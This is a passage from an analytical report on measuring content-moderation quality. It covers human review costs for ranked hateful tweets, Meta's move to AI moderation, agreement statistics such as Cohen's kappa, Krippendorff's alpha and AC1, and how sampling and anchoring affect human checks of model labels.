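Yet the scores ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, a reviewer who read only that slice would read 32,000 tweets and find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 for someone reading at random. A classifier can therefore be useful for choosing which posts people review even when it is far too imprecise to remove posts.

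### What human review of the ranked posts would cost

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue in which moderators read the highest-ranked tweets first. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by a measure of its engagement (likes, replies and shares) in the first ten minutes, so that tweets many people were seeing ranked higher. Three moderators reviewed each tweet, and each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour. An eight-hour day of one moderator's work was therefore enough to fully review about 267 tweets.

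With the staff the company reported in late 2023, this would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. English, French and German benefited, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained almost unmoderated. The company had cut staff by then, so the 2022 workforce might have prevented more.

The cost of doing better depends heavily on the goal. These figures cover all eight languages, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

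| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators needed | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets takes less review because a few of the tweets get most of the engagement. Two thirds had no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% of all the hateful tweets had 80% of the total.

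For English alone, preventing 80% of engagement would cost about 1.3% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. For German it would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the €50 million maximum under the German law then in force. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of the technology's limits.

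The case is fairly strong for English and German but weaker for Arabic, which needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result. The simulation is also optimistic in places. It assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before more people see it. It uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure success, whereas a real platform would need to predict which tweets will spread later. Wages are the only cost it includes. On the other hand, it uses three reviewers for every tweet, which is more than platforms typically use, and newer language models might rank tweets better than Perspective did.

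### Meta's move to AI review

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI to rank posts while people make the decisions, but Meta is giving its models more of the decisions. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those about appeals against account loss and reports to the police.

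Meta planned to go beyond the half of content review that Hutchinson reported for June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, put the target at more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta said its reason was quality.

Meta's evidence for better quality is two averages from a November statement to the Guardian, which Dupré (2026) quotes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta said that in its latest tests, its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations. Both figures are relative, so the systems made about 87 mistakes for every 100 that human reviewers made, and found about 110 violations for every 100 that people found.

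These gains are much smaller than the ones Meta reported in March. In its early tests, the systems had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The March examples may have come from the areas where the systems did best.

Little is public about the tests behind the two averages, which heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* describes as internal. Meta explained in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) that it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently beats current methods. Each model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, which Meta did not specify. The company did not say whether the tests behind the November figures followed this procedure. Its statement also did not give the number of posts,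 the languages and policies covered, or how Meta counted violations that both people and models had missed. Without these details, outsiders cannot work out the precision or recall of either the models or the people.

According to Dupré's account of the Guardian's report, employees described the results very differently, and one called the situation "really a mess". They said the systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and users found it harder to get a wrong decision reversed.

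Both accounts could be true, because an average over all content can improve while results get worse in a small language or for a difficult kind of post, and the employees' complaints concern those cases. Staff who deal with complaints also see failures far more often than successes, and some of them have watched colleagues lose their jobs. Error rates for each language and policy, for both the models and the reviewers they replaced, would do much to settle the question.

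The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, had early, confidential access to the deployment. It is drawing on that access for an inquiry into how the whole industry should use language models in moderation, announced on October 1, 2026 in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The board has asked for public comments on how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a post should go to a person, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. In March it had welcomed Meta's plans, partly because they might spare reviewers some disturbing material, but it also called for independent oversight and enough published data to judge how well the models perform.

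## Measures of agreement and what they hide

Studies of model labelling often report agreement with human raters as a single number, which depends heavily on the measure the researchers choose. The same labels can score 90% on one measure and below zero on another.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the model and the human raters agreed on 80 violations and 855 harmless posts, so raw agreement was 93.5%.

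Two annotators can agree on many items without reading any of them. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, includes an example from earlier work in which 95% of items belong to one of two categories. Two people who label at random in those proportions agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. With equally likely labels, chance agreement falls from a half with two labels to a third with three.

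Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator used the labels as often as they actually did, but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse. In the 1,000-post example, the human raters flagged 10% of posts and the model flagged 12.5%. Pₑ is therefore 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875 = 0.80, and kappa is 0.135 / 0.20, or about 0.68.

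Here are two more invented sets of 1,000 posts, both with 90% raw agreement:

| | Each flags 500 posts | Each flags 50 posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 450 | 0 |
| Only the human rater flags | 50 | 50 |
| Only the model flags | 50 | 50 |
| Neither flags | 450 | 900 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

If a model and a human rater each flag 50 of 1,000 posts as violations, but none of the same ones, they still agree on 90% of the posts because neither flagged the other 900. Anyone who used this model to find violations would miss every post the human rater flagged.

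### More raters, missing labels and ordered labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of raters who agree:

Pᵢ = Σ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of raters and nᵢⱼ is how many of them gave item i label j. If two of three raters flag a post, only one of the three pairs agrees, so Pᵢ is 1/3. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all items. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

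Suppose three raters label 1,000 posts. All three flag 20 posts, two flag another 30, one flags another 50, and nobody flags the remaining 900. Observed agreement (Pₒ) is 94.7%. Of the 3,000 labels, 170 are flags, or 5.7%, so the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 89.3% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.50.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't, and alpha is then almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For ordered labels such as severity ratings, a larger gap can count as a larger distance.

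Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four raters and 12 items in which 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only a single label, which is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with, leaving 40 labels in the calculation. For these same labels, alpha is 0.743 if the five categories are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

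| Measure | Raters | Missing labels | Ordered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses only items both labelled | Treats every mismatch alike |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Uses only items both labelled | Needs the weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, the same number for each item | Not in the standard form | Treats every mismatch alike |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |

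Weighted Cohen's kappa gives partial credit when two raters choose different but nearby labels. The penalty grows in proportion to the gap between the labels under linear weighting, and with the square of the gap under quadratic weighting.

Fleiss' kappa pools the raters' label frequencies, as alpha does, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps them separate, so Fleiss' kappa does not generalise Cohen's despite its name. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, calls alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with complete, unordered labels, but this holds only roughly, and only when both annotators use each label at similar rates. Suppose a model flags 600 of 1,000 posts and a person flags 50, all of them among the model's 600. They agree on 45% of posts. Cohen's kappa is 0.07, because two annotators with these flagging rates would agree on 41% by chance. Alpha is −0.25, because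 it treats the difference in flagging rates as part of the disagreement.

Artstein and Poesio argue that the choice of agreement coefficient should depend on whether "chance" means chance agreement between these two annotators or between any two drawn from the same pool. Flagging twelve times as many posts as a person does is a serious fault in a moderation model, and Krippendorff's alpha penalises it more heavily than Cohen's kappa does.

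### Is a low kappa at low prevalence a flaw?

In part of Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter sample, three native speakers also marked whether each tweet was a scam or contained adult content. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both labels, but Fleiss' kappa averaged only 0.25 for scams across the eight languages, compared with 0.71 for adult content. For scams, it ranged from 0.13 in Indonesian to 0.39 in Arabic. Tonneau and colleagues explain that scams are rare and harder to label consistently than adult content.

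Many statisticians regard low values like these as partly an artefact, known as the kappa paradox. When nearly all items belong to one category, expected agreement is close to 100%, so a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply. If one annotator gives every item the same label, observed and expected agreement are equal and kappa is exactly 0, even if the other annotator differs on only one item in a thousand. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that used models to label social media posts about AI harms, reports kappas of 0.000 that arose this way.

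A popular alternative is AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no labels this is

Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of items that the two annotators flag. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, this quantity can never exceed 0.5. It also shrinks as flags become rarer, so AC1 stays high where kappa falls. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which tested models at choosing relevant research papers, used AC1 on the grounds that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one category dominates.

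*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement always comes from a model of how annotators would behave if they ignored the items, because nobody observes it directly. The paper cites Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes that model instead of repairing kappa. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, kappa and AC1 values cannot be compared, and the verbal scales for kappa do not apply to AC1.

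In the example where the model and the human rater never flag the same post, AC1's expected agreement is only 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.89. This is higher than the 0.80 it gives when each flags half the posts and they share 450 flags. AC1 would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know whether two annotators recognise the same violations.

Kappa has a more useful interpretation for rare labels than its critics suggest. If a share p of all labels are flags, and one rater has flagged an item, it follows from the formula for Fleiss' kappa that the chance of another rater also flagging it is

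p + κ(1 − p)

When p is small, this is close to kappa. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, a second rater would therefore have confirmed only a little over a quarter of scam flags, compared with over 70% of flags for adult content. The 97% figure hides this difference. Because the scam labels were weak, the team sensibly rechecked their finding that scams disappeared from Twitter much more often than hate speech. It held whether they counted every tweet that any rater had marked as a scam or only those that two or all three had marked.

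Still, a low kappa does not mean that the annotators or the model have become worse. The following table takes the model from the earlier example, which catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, and changes only how common violations are:

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 94% | 80% |
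| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 64% | 80% |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 | 0.94 | 14% | 80% |

The model behaves the same way in every row, but raw agreement and AC1 rise as violations become rarer, while kappa and precision fall. For anyone who would act on the flags, the drop in kappa correctly reflects that they become less reliable, since 86% of them are wrong in the last row. But kappa would be misleading for comparing two models tested on data with different prevalence.

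Reporting precision and recall separately for the rare and the common label resolves much of the dispute. When the model and the human rater flag none of the same posts, both measures are about 95% for harmless posts but zero for violations, which shows the problem without any argument about chance.

The same approach works when two people label the items and neither is the reference. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one yes-or-no question 11.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. These figures imply that a second annotator would agree with a first annotator's "yes" about 48% of the time and with a "no" about 93% of the time. The two percentages are consistent with both coefficients and are much easier to use.

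Which measure of agreement matters depends on the purpose. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), Dube, Zhu and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and team members checked the labels their software had produced. The reviewers judged 89% to 95% of the theme and topic labels adequate, yet kappa between them was as low as 0.07, for the themes of comments. Dube and colleagues attribute this to prevalence rather than substantive disagreement. That is reasonable if the aim is to estimate what share of the labels is adequate, but the reviewers could not reliably identify which labels were bad. At a kappa of 0.07, and assuming that both reviewers rejected labels about equally often, the second would reject only about 12% to 17% of the labels the first had rejected.

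The same caution applies to the vocabulary that Claude helped build. A satisfaction rate above 90% does not show whether two experts would have objected to the same entries.

Precision and recall treat either the human's or the model's labels as correct, and when violations are rare, a sample may contain too few of them for a stable estimate. The simplest way to deal with the choice of measure is to publish the four counts (both flag, only the person flags, only the model flags, neither flags), so readers can calculate any of these figures themselves.

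### The direction and severity of errors

Cohen's kappa stays the same if the model's labels and the human rater's are swapped, so it does not show whether the model flags too much or too little. In the earlier example, the model missed 20 of 100 violations and wrongly flagged 45 harmless posts, for a kappa of 0.68. A model that flagged fewer posts, missing 44 violations and wrongly flagging 4 harmless posts, would also have a kappa of 0.68. The two models suit different uses, as high and low cut-offs do.

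F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also combines the two kinds of error. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* therefore reports separately how many relevant papers each model wrongly discards. Two models with similar F1 scores can differ greatly on this count. Reviewers usually catch a wrongly kept paper when they read the full text, but a wrongly discarded paper is left out of the review.

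Agreement measures also hide severity, because a missed threat of violence and a missed insult each count as one disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues' raters labeled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Under that measure, calling a hateful tweet neutral counts as no greater a disagreement than calling it offensive. To learn about severity, the team had two raters separately divide the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent, with a pooled Cohen's kappa of 0.65.

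Weights can restore some of this information. Cohen's weighted kappa allows unequal weights in the two directions, so that a missed threat counts as a more serious disagreement than a false alarm. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Artstein and Poesio warn that different choices produce different values for the same labels, which makes the results hard to interpret. They also point out that agreement does not establish truth, since two observers may share a prejudice. If a model and its human raters all misread a reclaimed slur as an attack, their shared error counts as agreement on every measure here.

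### Comparing groups of raters

People often disagree about hate speech for defensible reasons, which limits how well any model can match them. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed judging one group of raters against another with this limit in mind. Their framework, xRR, starts with cross-kappa, which uses only pairs made up of one rater from each group:

κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

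Here dₒ is how often such pairs disagree about the same item, and dₑ is how often they would disagree if their labels came from items picked at random. A second measure, normalised cross-kappa, divides the result by the agreement within the groups:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(IRR₁ × IRR₂)

IRR₁ and IRR₂ are the kappas within each group. The result is close to 1 if the two groups agree with each other as much as the disagreement within each group allows.

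Wong and colleagues tested this on judgments of facial expressions from three cities. For awe, raters in Mexico City and Budapest had a cross-kappa of 0.08, but kappa within each city was also low, at 0.12, so the normalised value was 0.69. The two groups were fairly similar, and both found the task hard. For contentment, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed well within each city (0.45 and 0.64) but had a cross-kappa of −0.03, so each group had a consistent view that the other did not share.

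Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, applied xRR to hate speech. They used one Spanish and two English datasets, with three human labels for each post. They treated three small open language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1) as a second group of raters. The prompt did not define hate speech and allowed only the answer "True" or "False".

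Mean kappa among the human raters was 0.78 on the Spanish data and about 0.50 on each English dataset. Nemo's kappa against the human majority was 0.30 to 0.34, while the other two models scored between −0.02 and 0.05. Normalised cross-kappa was higher, at 0.36 to 0.41. Piot and colleagues take this to mean that the models partly reproduce human patterns but are less reliable than human raters.

Much of the apparent improvement comes from the division. The reported figures imply a cross-kappa of only about 0.12 to 0.15 before division. The models agreed poorly with one another, so the divisor was small and raised the result. Dividing this way is appropriate if the raters in a group are interchangeable and differ mainly by chance, as Wong and colleagues assume, but three different models are not interchangeable. On one English dataset, Nemo wrongly flagged 7,175 posts and missed 620 hateful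 ones, while Llama wrongly flagged 691 and missed 2,794.

The formula's result also depends on which measure of agreement goes into it. On that dataset, the models' mean Cohen's kappa was 0.24, but their Fleiss' kappa was −0.03, because Fleiss' kappa pools the models' very different flagging rates and counts the differences as disagreement. The formula would not work with the negative value, since it would require the square root of a negative number. Wong and colleagues suggest that a comparison with experts could divide by the experts' agreement alone, which would give a lower result here, roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

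### Ranking systems with unreliable labels

A model that mislabels many posts may still be useful for telling which of two classifiers is better, provided that its errors affect both about equally. Piot and colleagues tested this by simulating progressively worse classifiers, flipping a growing share of the human majority labels at random. They then scored every classifier by F1, once against the human labels and once against a model's labels, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

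| Labels used for scoring | Kappa with human majority | Kendall's tau |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nemo, Spanish data | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Llama, Spanish data | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek version, Spanish data | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Nemo, Measuring Hate Speech (English) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Llama, Measuring Hate Speech (English) | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek version, Measuring Hate Speech (English) | −0.02 | −0.75 |

Although Llama's labels on the Spanish data were barely better than chance, they ranked the classifiers in nearly the right order. But the F1 scores based on them differed from the human-based scores by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for Nemo. On Measuring Hate Speech, the DeepSeek version ranked the classifiers in almost the reverse order.

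This is a lenient test. Random flips weaken the correlation between a classifier's answers and the human labels, so a model whose labels correlate even weakly and positively with the human ones can be used to tell which classifier has had more flips. Real classifiers make systematic errors. One may miss coded slang while another flags any mention of a minority, and a model that makes the same mistake as one of them will rank it too high, a situation the experiment did not include. The models were also small, so their low kappas are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would perform with a full policy in the prompt.

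Piot and colleagues recommend checking the ranking against human labels on the data in question before relying on it. That check would be more convincing if it used real classifiers, including some that share the labelling model's likely blind spots.

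## How the human check is drawn and carried out

An agreement figure describes only the items that people checked, and it can change if they see the model's answer before giving their own. Researchers must therefore decide which items to check and what to show the people checking them. The satisfaction rate of over 90% for the vocabularies that Claude filtered and described depends on both decisions, but Liartis and colleagues don't fully explain either.

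### What a 10% sample can show

Two legal experts reviewed about 390 English and 164 French entries. Even a perfectly random sample of that size leaves some uncertainty. If reviewers are satisfied with a share p of n entries, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An interval calculated this way contains the true share in about 95% of random samples. The formula works poorly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%, so the intervals below use a refinement, the Wilson interval. If the experts were satisfied with exactly 90% of the entries they saw, the interval is about 87% to 93% for English and 84% to 94% for French.

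The width of the interval depends far more on the number of entries checked than on the percentage checked. Checking 390 entries out of 39,000 would give almost the same interval as checking 390 out of 3,904. Halving the width takes about four times as many entries.

The intervals also assume that the sample was drawn at random. Liartis and colleagues call their sample representative but do not describe how they drew it, and they give a single figure for English and French combined. If the experts had been satisfied with 94% of the English entries and 82% of the French ones, the combined figure would still have been just over 90%.

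The sample is even less informative about individual categories. A tenth of the English vocabulary would include about 119 of the 1,194 entries labelled with ethnicity, but only eight or nine of the 85 labelled with age and about four of the 38 labelled with addiction, too few to judge whether Claude handles insults about addiction well.

### Checking what the model rejected

Claude discarded 7,406 English and 2,105 French candidates, and it is unclear whether the experts saw any of them. If 90% of the 3,904 terms it kept belong in the vocabulary, that is about 3,514 correct terms. If Claude wrongly dropped 5% of the English rejects, about 370 derogatory terms are missing and recall is 90% (3,514 out of 3,884). If it wrongly dropped 15%, about 1,110 are missing and recall is 76%. Precision is 90% in both cases, so checking only the kept terms would not reveal the difference.

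Finding few errors among the rejects is reassuring only if the sample is large. When people check n items and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a rule of thumb based on 95% confidence. If people checked 100 English rejects and found no errors, up to about 220 terms could still have been wrongly dropped. If they checked 300, that limit would fall to about 74.

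Reviewers can find more errors for the same effort by concentrating on the rejects most likely to be wrong, here perhaps the terms that Wiktionary's editors marked as derogatory rather than merely vulgar. A team could check one in five of the derogatory terms and one in 50 of the others. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each error in the first group as five and each error in the second as 50. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a related method. They use a model's scores to guide a random sample, then correct their estimates for the unequal chances of selection.

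### Why equal samples give precision but not recall

Many researchers check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Values?*, where they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter out sexual, violent and derogatory posts before their annotators saw them. The filter removed 1,937 of 89,383 posts. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts. One agreed with the model on 84.9% of them and the other on 93.0%.

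The share of the 100 flagged posts that a person confirms is a direct estimate of precision. Recall is harder, because the sample contains about one in 19 of the flagged posts but only one in 874 of the unflagged ones. Agreement of 93% leaves 14 errors among the 200 posts. Epstein and colleagues do not report how the errors were divided, but suppose that ten were false alarms and four were misses:

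| | Posts checked | Judged unsafe | Posts in the full set | Estimated unsafe posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 100 | 90 | 1,937 | 1,743 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 4 | 87,446 | 3,498 |

In the full set, the model would have caught 1,743 of about 5,241 unsafe posts, a recall of 33%, compared with 96% in the sample, where it flagged 90 of 94. Even if the reviewers had found no unsafe posts among the 100 unflagged ones in the sample, the full set could still have contained about 2,600 missed posts, which would put recall at 40%.

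Epstein and colleagues give no recall figure for this filter, but they report 0.695 for a second filter, which removed incomprehensible posts. They measured it on a similar sample, rebalanced so that human raters had judged half of the posts comprehensible. The figure strictly describes only the rebalanced sample, but it is probably less misleading than one for the first filter would be, because the second filter kept 63% of posts and the comprehensible and incomprehensible groups were closer in size before rebalancing.

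### Two samples from Bluesky

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured precision and recall with separate samples. Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can check them. Its system relies on image classifiers, fixed rules and human moderators, but checking a language model poses the same sampling problem.

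The team measured precision by checking 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, and judged 83.7% of them unsafe. It measured recall by checking 1,000 posts drawn at random from everything published in 2025. It judged 27 of these unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, so recall was 22%.

The sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 11% to 41%. Bluesky clearly missed most of what the raters considered harmful, but the estimate is too imprecise to track modest improvements. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take about 270 unsafe posts, which would require a random sample of about 10,000 posts.

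The precision figure also depends on how the team drew the sample, which had about 111 posts for each of nine labels. Precision ranged from 51% for "rude" to 100% for "porn". The 83.7% figure gives each label equal weight, but Bluesky applied "porn" to 7.4 million posts and "rude" to only 220,000. Weighting by how often Bluesky used each label gives a precision of about 95%. Equal samples were still a good choice, because a simple random sample of 1,000 labelled posts would have included only about 20 labelled "rude" and one labelled "self-harm".

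The team also searched for unsafe posts that Bluesky's automatic labelling had missed. For each of 336 posts with images that Bluesky had labelled automatically, it found the most similar unlabelled post among 40 million. It set aside 47 that a reconstruction of Bluesky's rules flagged, checked the other 289 and judged 36 of them unsafe. The random sample of 1,000 had turned up only four such posts. In 22 of the 36, the classifier's score fell just short of a cut-off, and in the other 14 the classifier had detected something relevant that no rule covered.

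Singh and colleagues chose the posts for their resemblance to known violations, so the share that were unsafe is little evidence of the share of all violations that Bluesky overlooked. The result therefore can't serve as a lower bound on how much the automated labels miss, although the team treats it as one. Estimating how often a system fails requires a sample with known chances of selection, though a targeted search is good for finding out why it fails.

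### Seeing the model's answer first

The experts who checked the vocabularies saw Claude's answers. In a blind review, people label the items without seeing the model's answers. This matters because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a bias called anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

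| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Excerpts with the theme "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 (plain text) |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

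GPT-4's score rose because the human labels moved towards its own, which stayed the same throughout. The suggestions would also have changed the study's findings, since one of the rarest motives for vaccination became one of the more common. The suggestions did not save time either, although workers shown them had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were.

The experiment had no expert labels for comparison, so it does not show that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 themes to consider, people working alone probably overlooked some that a suggestion could have reminded them of. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that suggestions may sway specialists less than crowd workers, and may have less influence when the task is clearer.

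Anchoring also occurs on questions that have a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any figure they rejected. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors than those favourable to it, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

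Experts checking the vocabularies could approve an entry with no further work, but might have to rewrite a paragraph if they rejected it, which may have biased them toward approval. They were paid specialists, so the bias may have been small, but no blind comparison measured it. One remedy is to record first whether each entry is acceptable and make the corrections later, preferably with someone else doing them.

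Agreement between reviewers is also less informative when they have all seen the same suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. A high kappa between two people who have both read Claude's verdict may partly reflect Claude's influence on both.

To check the filter blind, a team would give raters each term and the dictionary definitions Claude received, but not Claude's verdict. It would also mix kept and rejected terms, because a rater who knows that a batch contains only kept terms knows the verdicts. Raters checking a platform's labels should see whatever context its moderators had. Singh and colleagues showed raters each reply without the post it answered, and the raters agreed with Bluesky on 71.5% of labelled replies and 90.9% of other labelled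 posts.

Hiding the model's answer from raters does not guarantee that their labels are independent. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. If raters do this, the human check may be comparing one model's labels with another's.

With blind labelling, annotators also lose the benefit of seeing what the model detected and they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts in several languages reveal about their writers, kept this benefit by having annotators make their own judgment before they saw the model's. An expert later reviewed the cases where the two differed. In one case, the writer of a text in Italian complained that something did not look vegetarian. The model correctly inferred that the writer was vegetarian, which the annotators had overlooked.

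Reviewing only the items on which the model and the human raters disagree makes the model look more accurate. If a model and a human rater agree on 900 of 1,000 items, and an expert sides with the model on half of the other 100, the model's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. It could not have fallen, because the expert didn't review the 900 agreements, some of which may be mistakes that the model and the rater share. Researchers can correct for this by having the expert also review a random sample of the agreements, without being told which items are agreements.

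### Checking descriptions and explanations

The usual way to check a model's descriptions and explanations is to have people grade them on a rating scale. Liartis and colleagues used one for the explanations that their finished system gives when it flags a tweet, which are separate from the descriptions in the vocabularies. The 18 people who had labelled the tweets rated each explanation from 1 to 5, once for content (whether it was relevant, complete and correct) and once for fluency. They saw explanations from Claude and from smaller open models in mixed order. Claude's averages were:

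| Language | Content | Fluency |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| French | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Greek | 3.35 | 4.12 |

Fluency scored higher than content in every language, and the gap was widest in Greek. If the team had asked for one overall rating, high fluency could have hidden some of the weakness in content.

The content score also mixes the quality of the explanation with whether the rater agrees with the verdict. If a rater thinks a tweet is harmless, no explanation of why it is hateful can score well. Liartis and colleagues attribute the lower Greek score largely to such false alarms. Reporting the ratings separately for correct flags and false alarms would show how well Claude explains its correct verdicts.

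Raters who gave low scores could also say what was wrong. In English and Greek, more than half of the problems they reported with Claude's explanations were irrelevant information. They almost never reported incorrect details. This may mean that Claude made few factual errors, or that the raters seldom looked facts up. The vocabulary descriptions include claims about history that Claude supplied from memory. A stricter check of these descriptions would split each one into claims and have a reviewer look for a source for each claim.

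Anthropic manually reviewed each stage of Clio, a system in which Claude summarises users' conversations, groups similar ones and gives each group a title (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Reviewers compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% accurate. They also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 groups and judged 97% of the group titles accurate, with an interval of about 94% to 99%. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

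About half of the material came from ordinary traffic and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. This ensured that the reviewers saw enough harmful content, but it means the combined figures do not describe typical use. Summaries were 93% accurate for ordinary conversations and 98% for flagged ones, while titles were 99% and 96% accurate. The faulty summaries mostly left out some of the requests in a long conversation, and the inaccurate titles for flagged groups were mostly too vague about the harm. A reviewer who asks only whether the text contains anything false can easily miss both faults.

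Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on material with known answers. They had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a second set about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%, partly because Claude was evasive when writing the conversations. To test a word list similarly, one could plant among the candidates some terms that experts have already classified. This can reveal missed terms with little effort, but the planted terms are likely to be well known and so easier to classify than the rest.

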